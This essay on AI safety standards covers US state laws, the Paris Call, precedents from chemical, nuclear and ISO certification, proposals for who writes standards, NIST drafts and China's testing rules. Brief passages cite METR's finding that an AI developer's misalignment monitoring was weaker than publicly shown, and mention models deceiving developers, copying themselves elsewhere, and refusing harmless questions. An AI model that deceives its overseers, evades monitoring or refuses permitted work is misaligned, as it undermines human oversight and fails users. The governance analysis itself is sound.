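California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts pressure on developers through disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

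SB 53 does not name a standard or say how much of one a company must use. A developer could comply by describing a fairly modest use of the NIST framework. The law has more force once a company has published its own framework, because the company can then face a penalty of up to $1 million each time it breaks its published rules. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. In the safety game from the economic models, a company still does better by breaking a rule if following it costs more than the likely fine, unless customers or investors also react. Earlier versions of the bill would have required independent audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

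New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would bring it close to California's law. The amended version contains a similar reference to standards. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Its requirements are due to take effect in January 2027. Texas instead rewards companies for following NIST's framework, by letting those accused of breaking its AI law cite substantial compliance as part of their defence.

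### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reports that the declaration remains open to new signatories. This probably explains the additional governments, but not the missing company.

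Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the declaration. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion. Google had signed the EU code, which has legal consequences, but a company may have little to gain from a declaration that offers no protection from fines.

The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, so the promise requires nothing where there are no such standards. Developers also agree to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", without saying who decides what is appropriate. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

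The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them, though the declaration gives no date for the repository. This promise is easier to check because outsiders will be able to see whether the repository exists and which companies have contributed.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

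The closest precedent for developers' voluntary commitments may be Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1988. Four years earlier, a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and chemical companies everywhere had lost public trust. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. In the early years, no outsider checked whether they complied, and the association did not expel members who fell short.

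In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The plants had to report their toxic releases to the government. King and Lenox weighted each release by the toxicity of the chemical and estimated how much a plant of the same size in the same industry would normally release. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved against that benchmark.

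Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to take part, and members improved more slowly than non-members. A before-and-after comparison of members would have missed their slower improvement because pollution was falling across the industry. For example, if members cut their releases by 30% while similar non-members cut theirs by 40%, the trade association could truthfully advertise the 30% cut even though its members had improved less than non-members.

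Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a more negative conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They used differences in regulatory pressure to account for companies choosing whether to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. But in a companion study, they found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of roughly 70%. Both estimates depend on the assumption that regulatory pressure affected pollution and accidents only through membership, which is hard to prove.

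The two results can be partly reconciled by looking at who is harmed. An explosion can wreck the company's own plant and kill its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on neighbours. A code of good practice may help companies do what already serves their interests, even without inspections. An AI standard could similarly do more to prevent data breaches and outages, which hurt the developer, than to prevent harms that mostly affect other people.

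### Certified companies and similar uncertified ones

Certification to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, requires an outside audit, which Responsible Care originally lacked. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others, even after accounting for their earlier emissions and their record of obeying the law.

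Certified facilities differ widely around this average. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that facilities that put ISO 14001 into daily practice had better environmental performance than certified facilities that implemented it poorly. The poor implementers did no better than uncertified facilities. Auditors had passed both good and poor implementers, so customers could not tell them apart by the certificate alone.

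*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those certified to ISO 9001 with uncertified ones in the same industry and region. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. This is a reasonable result for a standard that is mainly about quality, not safety. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar structure, so it may also do more for a company's sales than for the people its systems affect.

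A management standard that targets harm can apparently reduce it. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) examined OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001, using certification firms' records and official American injury data. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but after accounting for that, certification still led to about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses. Employers can count injuries at work fairly easily and often pay for them through insurance, which gives them a reason to use the standard properly. So far, harm from AI is generally harder to count, and companies don't often pay for it through insurance.

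### What inspections and penalties add

These studies differ in their methods and industries, so they can't isolate the effect of an audit. Two randomised studies come closer.

California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the regulator did not select. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. Because the inspectors could impose fines, these results reflect the combined effect of inspection and the threat of a penalty.

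Auditors' honesty can also depend on who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants. For about half, they assigned the auditor at random, paid it from a central fund and rechecked some of its readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Companies choose and pay their own auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, as they do for most management standards. The same reform would be possible for ISO/IEC 42001 if certification firms or large customers paid into a common fund.

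In nuclear power, for example, companies inspect one another. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps its reports confidential but tells the chief executives how their plants compare. The industry's insurer also takes INPO's grades into account.

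Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the American nuclear industry's self-regulation through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked because another serious accident anywhere could have closed the whole industry. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. But every American operator belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group, and the government tightened its own rules in the same period.

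The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO, a private inspector, had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut it down after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then sent its criticisms to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. INPO's criticisms had more effect once the regulator had shown that it would close a reactor.

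The threat of expulsion can also affect who joins. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that heavy polluters were less likely to join those with explicit sanctions for bad behaviour. Without sanctions, a company with a poor record can easily improve its reputation by joining. The Frontier Model Forum brings leading AI developers together much as INPO does for nuclear operators, but it doesn't grade its members.

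### What outside reviews of AI developers have found

Researchers have used mostly public information to check whether AI companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that developers made to the American government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

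These scores measure what companies disclosed. A developer with excellent security might say nothing about it, since details could help attackers, and would score zero. The low score does show that outsiders could not confirm that most of the companies had kept the commitment. Disclosure has not improved steadily either. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency rose from 37 to 58 out of 100 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The index changed its criteria for 2025, so stricter marking may explain part of the fall.

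A reviewer with access to confidential material can learn more. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

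METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A checklist based on published documents would have missed this. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, that reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

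Anthropic deserves some credit for letting an outside group publish such criticism. But METR can't fine a developer or stop a release, and a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one. METR is in a similar position to INPO at Peach Bottom before the regulator acted.

### The missing link to fewer incidents

No published study appears to have linked the adoption of an AI standard to fewer incidents. *LAAF* (2026) describes even the evidence on ISO/IEC 42001 adoption as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research reporting that the standard improved resilience, reputation and customer trust at logistics and health care organisations. A company can gain all of these without making its AI systems safer.

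Companies' own opinions are weak evidence of whether responsible-AI policies reduce incidents. In Stanford HAI's survey, 25% of organisations said their policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. Yet only 8% reported having had any AI incident, the same share as the year before. Some of the organisations that credited their policies may have prevented incidents, but they had no way to observe the ones they prevented. Others may have assumed that the policy worked.

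Public records can't settle the question either. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, while companies were receiving their first certificates. Far more people were using AI, and journalists were paying more attention to it, so the rise doesn't show that standards failed. A useful study would need data on how heavily each company's systems were used, as well as how often they caused harm.

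The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The small number of certificates also makes the effect of certification hard to detect. Suppose that 8% of uncertified companies have an incident in a year and that certification lowers this to 6%, a larger improvement than the one found for OHSAS 18001. If researchers compared 350 certified companies with 350 similar uncertified ones, the difference of two percentage points would be about the same size as the random error. They would need about 2,500 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

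Researchers could make progress with fewer companies by counting smaller failures, such as blocked attacks or wrong decisions that staff caught in time. Certification firms already have the dates of each audit and could share them with researchers in confidence, as they did for the OHSAS study. California's incident reports will be less useful, because the state plans to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Researchers won't be able to match those to certified companies.

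## Proposals for who should write AI safety standards

Proposals for who should write AI safety standards differ mainly in how much they leave to private committees. Where a proposal doesn't mention money or revision, the table gives the current practice of the institutions it relies on.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | How the text changes | Why companies would comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
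| Private consensus standards | Participants in open standards bodies | Mostly companies, with public help for poorer participants | The body revises it, or a rival standard replaces it | Customers, lawsuits, the threat of new laws |
| Compulsory disclosure | Standards bodies choose the tests; local decision makers judge the results | AI providers | European standards procedure | The AI Act |
| Existing international bodies | National delegations at ISO and IEC | Participants, including AI labs | ISO and IEC procedure | Trade treaties, national laws, large buyers |
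| Government safety institutes | The institutes, or ISO and IEC with their advice | Taxpayers | Regular updates by a small group, or ISO and IEC procedure | National laws, imitation abroad |
| Lessons from other sectors | Existing public and private bodies | Companies, with help for small ones | Regular meetings and trials of how well standards work | Accredited certifiers, public blacklists |
| NIST's zero drafts | A private standards body, starting from NIST's text | Taxpayers, then the body's participants | The body's own procedure | Nothing new |
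| US agent standards initiative | Industry committees and open-source projects | Companies, with public money for research | Each committee or project decides | The need to connect to other systems |
| China's programme | A committee under state supervision | The state and participating companies | The government approves a new edition | Registration before launch |

### The case for private standards bodies

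Mueller and Yoo make the fullest case for private consensus standards. They call these standards a "second-best" choice, because no real institution can be expert, fast, democratic and cheap to enforce at once. They prefer standards bodies to conventional regulators on grounds of decentralisation, expertise, agility and scale.

Decentralisation lets users find out which standard works. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because of its range and speed. Standards bodies compete too. Tim Berners-Lee and other early web developers founded the W3C because they were tired of the IETF's slow debates. But competition rewards qualities that buyers can see, such as a strong wireless signal, and the buyer of an AI system may never notice a weak safety test.

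Mueller and Yoo argue that companies have more expertise than regulators, who can't match private salaries of up to $800,000 for a new AI PhD, and that developers are the first to see how their systems fail. This is true of the industry as a whole, but a standards committee gets only the experts companies choose to send. CEN and CENELEC's AI committee attributed part of its delay to having many members who had never drafted a standard.

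Their argument about agility relies on two cases. EU lawmakers spent over a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system would have a single purpose, and had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. California's bill SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with much less training compute.

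Mueller and Yoo find it hard to imagine developers being surprised by their own advances. But standards committees were surprised by such advances, and the title of the draft that will replace ISO/IEC TS 4213 still doesn't mention any text-generating task. The AI Act took 39 months from the Commission's proposal to publication, and EN 18286, the first standard written to support it, took almost as long, at 38 months from the Commission's request.

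The clearest advantage of private standards is scale, since laws stop at borders and talks on international rules for data have stalled repeatedly. A developer that can follow one standard everywhere saves the cost of adapting its system to each country. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that conflicting national laws can undermine this advantage, as happened when the European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fit the AI Act.

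### Their replies to the objections

Private standards are voluntary, and Mueller and Yoo accept that a standard on bias, for example, may cost a company money without winning it customers. They expect the threat of legislation to persuade companies to adopt such standards anyway. But a new law would affect the whole industry, so each company can leave it to the others to prevent one. Suppose a company would lose 1 by adopting a standard and 10 under a strict law, and its own refusal makes the law five percentage points more likely. It loses only 0.5 on average by refusing, so it refuses. The threat should work better on a few prominent developers, whose conduct can change lawmakers' minds, than on hundreds of small ones.

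Existing law is a better answer because it applies to each company separately. An employer that uses AI to select staff must still obey discrimination law, and people injured by a careless developer's system can sue. Courts may treat compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care, though not conclusive proof. However, victims first have to discover what harmed them, which is much harder after a rejected loan application than after a car crash.

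Critics also fear that companies will move their work to the most lenient standards body. Mueller and Yoo reply that charities and academics could stay and write a stricter standard, and that companies choosing the weaker one would face a public backlash. This assumes that charities could afford to write and maintain a standard without industry, and that the public would notice the difference. Research on ISO 14001 casts doubt on the second assumption, since it found that customers couldn't tell good implementers from poor ones.

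On industry capture of standards bodies, Mueller and Yoo point out that companies also dominate public rule-making. They cite a finding that industry groups communicated informally with the US Environmental Protection Agency 170 times more than public-interest groups did. They add that chip makers, cloud companies, model developers and app companies want different things from a standard. Those differences should help limit capture of documentation standards, because an app company needs to know the weaknesses of the model it builds on. They would help less with a rule that delayed new models, since all four kinds of company may profit from frequent releases.

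Their most useful suggestion is to require consensus within each group of participants. Under the usual definition, a committee can claim consensus over the objections of civil society members who make up 15% of participants, provided the other 85% agree and have made a real effort to resolve the objections. Requiring consensus within each group would let civil society block the text, but it would let companies block it too, so the committee would need a deadline or a tie-breaker. It would also need to check who belongs to which group, because the steel companies' recruits at NFPA could have joined any group with loose membership rules. ICANN, which manages internet names and addresses, divides its policymaking bodies by type of participant, and people still complain that companies selling domain names have too much influence.

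Mueller and Yoo also warn that a standard written ahead of the evidence may give people a false sense of safety. They attribute OSI's defeat by TCP/IP partly to OSI being planned in advance, whereas the IETF approved designs that already worked. But TCP/IP was also free and had a rich sponsor, so its success is only weak evidence for their point. The IETF could also wait for working code because a faulty experimental network harmed few people. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that waiting for proven methods of controlling dangerous AI exposes the public to the danger in the meantime.

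Their last reply concerns rivalry between states. They cite a report that Chinese companies expected their representatives to record proof of voting for Huawei's candidate in a leadership election at the mobile-network body 3GPP. They suggest giving governments an advisory role without a vote, as ICANN does, but a government that plans to enforce a safety standard will probably want more influence over it.

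Mueller and Yoo don't always follow their own principle that institutions should be compared as they exist. They concede that ISO and IEC, whose AI work is perhaps the most prominent, offer outsiders no formal way to take part directly and charge 199 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001. Their case therefore depends on standards bodies adopting better voting rules, becoming more open and funding places for poorer participants. A regulator reformed to the same degree might also compare well.

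### Who should make the value judgements

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius object to delegating rule-making to standards bodies at all. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argues that much of the real rule-making under the Act would take place in these bodies, which are private and have little experience with fundamental rights. The European Parliament can object to a standard but cannot veto it. Mueller and Yoo cite the paper and agree that a test for bias contains a judgement about how much discrimination to risk, but they think a more inclusive committee could make that judgement legitimately. The critics object that a wider range of volunteers would still have no mandate from the people affected.

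In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose that standards should specify minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people with legitimate local authority can make the ethical decisions. They reject having standards bodies answer hard ethical questions themselves, because the bodies would lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. They also reject having standards bodies only record existing consensus, because that would leave the unsettled questions to AI developers while giving everyone else a false sense of safety.

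If a hiring tool wrongly rejects a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, the standard under this proposal would specify how the provider should measure and publish the gap, but not how large a gap is acceptable. An employer, a works council or a regulator would decide that. The engineers on the committee would then address only questions they can answer. Applicants would be less protected if the employer decided alone, because the employer may care more about saving money on recruitment than about reducing the gap.

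Disclosure also works poorly for dangers that spread beyond the user. If a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, no local customer has the authority to accept that risk for everyone else. A national government could set a limit on that risk, or the European Commission could do so for the EU through common specifications. Either would still depend heavily on technical advice from developers.

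### Using the international bodies that already exist

In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) argued that AI policy didn't need new institutions, because international standards bodies already had ways to build agreement among experts and spread the resulting standards. Their cybersecurity standards had reached nearly 160 countries. Cihon wanted leading AI labs, which were mostly absent from standards committees, to hire or train people to take part in them. Researchers could also develop a standard independently and hand it to an international body.

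Part of the argument is that publicly committing to a standard can build trust between competing labs, because it reveals something about a lab's practices without publishing its research. Countries can also build on a modest first agreement. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, provided the framework for the later Montreal Protocol, which countries around the world adopted and enforced. However, the protocol is a treaty, whereas an ISO standard has no enforcement of its own.

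Cihon expected companies to be pressed to comply by trade treaties, national laws, government purchasing and customers. These pressures mostly affect products that are sold, and Cihon warned that companies have too little market incentive to adopt standards for basic research and other work far from becoming a product. Consistent with this warning, leading developers have since obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which they can show to customers, but have written their own rules for testing models for dangerous abilities.

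Cihon also considered whether standards might make AI more dangerous by making it cheaper to deploy, which would attract more money to research and intensify the race between labs. Cihon proposed adopting safety standards as well and building trust between developers. But companies will probably first adopt the standards that save them money, so the risk could grow before they adopt the safety standards.

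### Giving government safety institutes a role

Several governments set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024 to test advanced models and study their risks. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that these institutes have both technical knowledge and public authority, and don't depend on selling standards documents. It rates three ways of using them, the first of which would bring together the 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul declaration, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU.

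| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the Seoul signatories | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the others | Medium | Medium | High |
| The ISO/IEC committee on AI, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low |

Under the proposal, like-minded countries could agree on safety thresholds, the United States and China could agree on plans for responding to incidents, and the global committee could agree on vocabulary and technical interfaces. A small group could also finish writing a standard and then submit it to ISO and IEC.

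The ratings are informed judgements, and some are doubtful. CEN and CENELEC's members are fairly like-minded, but their AI committee missed two deadlines. The low rating for expertise at ISO and IEC also conflicts with Mueller and Yoo's confidence in private bodies. Both could be right if the experts work for companies while the national delegations consist mostly of standards specialists.

The institutes would need larger budgets and, in most countries, a new mandate, so their work would depend on the government in power. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the British one replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". Developers may hesitate to base long-term procedures on a standard whose sponsor can change direction after an election.

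### Lessons from banks, workplaces and medical devices

*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) draws on workshops about standards in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. Two think tanks organised the workshops: the Center for a New American Security, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They covered only fields with well-established standards, so they can't show why standards succeed, but the problems they uncovered are more informative.

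Companies choose the most profitable option a standard allows. An international rule lets large banks choose the size of their financial cushion within a set range, and they typically choose the smallest. If an AI standard let developers test a model for anywhere from two to eight weeks, many would probably test for two. The committee should therefore write a range only if its weakest value is acceptable.

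Small changes to a product can add up without triggering full testing, as happens with medical devices. American regulators can approve a new device quickly if it is similar enough to an approved one, which may itself have been approved this way. After several rounds, a device can differ greatly from anything that was fully tested. AI models change even more often. If a rule required full testing only when a quick check showed that an update had raised a model's rate of dangerous answers by more than 0.5 percentage points, ten updates adding 0.4 points each would raise the rate by 4 points without a full test. If each update were instead compared with the last fully tested version, the second would trigger a full test because the total increase would be 0.8 points.

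Under the American workplace inspection system, a small company can ask for a free visit from a consultant who doesn't report violations to the enforcement staff. Inspections stop until the case closes, and the company must fix the problems by then. Narayanan and colleagues recommend a similar office in the US Department of Commerce to help small companies with AI. They also propose that professional associations help small firms pay for standards.

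They also want the G7 countries to consider an AI version of the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Of 98 countries it had listed, 72 had made reforms and left the lists. Embarrassment may have played little part in these reforms, because the task force also calls for extra checks on dealings with the highest-risk countries. An AI list would need similar consequences, such as a ban on government purchases from listed companies. Its publishers would also have to be willing to name companies from G7 countries.

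New public regulation is not necessarily faster than private standards work. Narayanan and colleagues report that US workplace safety standards took more than seven years on average between 1981 and 2010. The European Commission estimates that European standards of all kinds take six years, so the private route saves less time than its supporters suggest.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to save standards committees time by giving them a nearly complete draft to start from. It announced the pilot in March 2025 and chose two of four possible topics: public documentation of AI models and datasets, and the testing and evaluation of AI. Anyone can comment by email, and outside organisations can host listening sessions. According to NIST, all submissions become part of the public record, so outsiders can see who asked for what. CEN and CENELEC's AI committee does not provide a record of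 this kind.

The first full draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), came out in July. NIST took comments until 16 September and said the next version might be the final one. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST then plans to submit the text to a standards body, which may change it. The testing document was still an outline when NIST last updated the project's page in July. It will set out a general approach rather than concentrate on particular tests.

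The documentation draft took 16 months, and the formal process is still to come. If the draft saves a committee a year of writing, the total time will still be longer, though later drafts may go faster. A good first draft also can't settle disputes between companies with conflicting interests. Simcoe found that such disputes accounted for a large part of the delay at the IETF.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) says the agency will have no more influence over the final standard than a typical contributor to a national body. This understates NIST's role, because the writer of a first draft has a lot of influence. NIST doesn't expect to maintain the text, so any corrections will depend on the standards body's timetable.

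NIST keeps control of some guidance. On 24 November it published a draft called *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. "SI" is short for superintelligence, and "uplift" usually means how much more people can do with an AI system than without it, for example in planning a cyberattack. The draft addresses the dangers that worry safety researchers more directly than a documentation template does. But NIST's guidance is normally voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

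### The American initiative on AI agents

NIST's initiative on AI agents, launched in February 2026, leaves most of the standards writing to industry and open-source projects, and NIST will share the research with the National Science Foundation. NIST justifies the initiative partly by the risk that agents from different companies won't work together. That risk gives companies a commercial reason to take part, which most safety standards don't offer.

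Identity is a promising subject for such a standard, since a company needs to know which agent is requesting its data and on whose behalf. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, is the second post in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. Blog posts are quick to write and easy to correct, but they are not binding. Experience with MCP suggests that companies will adopt a common identity format in their products sooner than strict rules on what an agent may do with that identity.

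### China's state-directed standards

China has moved faster by tying standards to permission to operate. The country's internet regulator supervises the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, and companies and research institutes help write the committee's drafts. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* mentions an early Chinese draft that set out tests for generative AI models to pass before registration.

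TC260 published the final requirements in February 2024, about six months after China's rules on generative AI took effect. A developer had to prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of harmless ones. The 5% limit is sensible because without it a developer could pass with a model that refused almost everything.

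A revised version became a national standard, GB/T 45654, and took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but services offered to the public that could influence opinion must register with the authorities, who assess them against its requirements. A separate standard on labelling AI-generated content has been compulsory since September 2025. Companies therefore have a much stronger reason to comply with these standards than with any voluntary American one.

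But the state also decides what counts as safe. Eight of the 31 risks concern violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, while the 2024 text set no test for whether a model deceives its developers or copies itself to another computer. The public can comment on drafts, but no independent body hears appeals from people who think the list protects the government more than the public.
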